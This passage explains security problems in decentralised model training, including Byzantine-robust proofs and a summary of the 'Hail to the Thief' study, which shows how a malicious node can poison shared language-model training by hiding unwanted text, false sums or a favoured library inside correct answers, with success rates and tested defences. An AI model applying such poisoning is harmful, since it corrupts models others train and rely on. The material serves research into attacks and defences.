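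Long suggests requiring each participant to prove that it performed its calculations correctly. A useful proof would have to take much less computation to produce and check than the calculation itself, and take up little space in messages. It would catch participants who fake their work, but not necessarily those who poison data, because if nodes choose their own training examples, an attacker can calculate correctly from false ones and still pass.

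In 2024, Long wrote that no system combined protection against Byzantine nodes with everything else needed to train models of more than 100 billion parameters over the internet. One proof he cites covers a Byzantine share of up to 9.09%, or one node in eleven, less than a third of the share Pham and colleagues use. He also notes that such methods do not extend to training in which each node holds only part of the model, which very large models require.

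An earlier volunteer project trained a language model with 72.5 million parameters in 22 days, mostly on consumer hardware. It took the simpler approach of admitting only people on an approved list and assuming that all their calculations were correct. Such a list makes a Sybil attack harder, because the attacker has to get each false identity approved. But a project that assumes every calculation is correct cannot measure how many participants are dishonest.

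### Poisoning tests on language models

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) tests what a dishonest participant could do in a form of decentralised language-model training where nodes exchange written answers instead of parameters. Each model writes several answers to a question, and an automatic check scores each one, usually on its format and final result. The nodes pool their answers, and each node trains its model to produce more answers like those that scored above the group's average.

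Because the score applies to the whole answer, an attacker can submit a correct solution with unwanted text in the middle, and honest models learn both. In the main tests, one of the four models (25%) was malicious. The honest models had 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 100 rounds.

| What the attacker tried to teach | Result in the honest models |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase in the explanation | Appeared in almost 100% of answers after about 40 rounds |
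| A false sum | About 90% success |
| Use of the attacker's software library | More than 50% success |
| Needlessly long answers | Answers more than doubled in length |

An attacker's influence on training can exceed its share of the answers, because the models learn to imitate only the correct ones. Suppose four nodes, one of them an attacker, each contribute three answers to a question. If all three of the attacker's answers are correct but only three of the nine honest ones are, the attacker supplies 25% of all the answers but half of the correct ones. If six of the honest answers were correct, it would supply only a third of the correct ones. The same share can therefore do more harm when the honest models are still weak. Blagoev and colleagues estimate that an attack works best when half the answers to a question are poisoned, but should still succeed when only a fifth are.

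One argument is that the number of participants makes no difference if the attackers' share stays the same. Two attackers among eight nodes supply the same proportion of the pooled answers as one among four. Unlike in gossip learning, every node trains on the same pool, so no honest node faces a higher local share of attackers than another.

Blagoev and colleagues also tested two defences. A node can check how likely its own model would have been to write a received answer, which works best when all nodes have the same model. It can also ask another language model to judge the answer. The defences stopped every attack except the one that made answers longer, which required a length limit because a long answer can still be correct. Both defences assess each answer separately, so unlike the median or trimmed mean, they do not depend on an honest majority.
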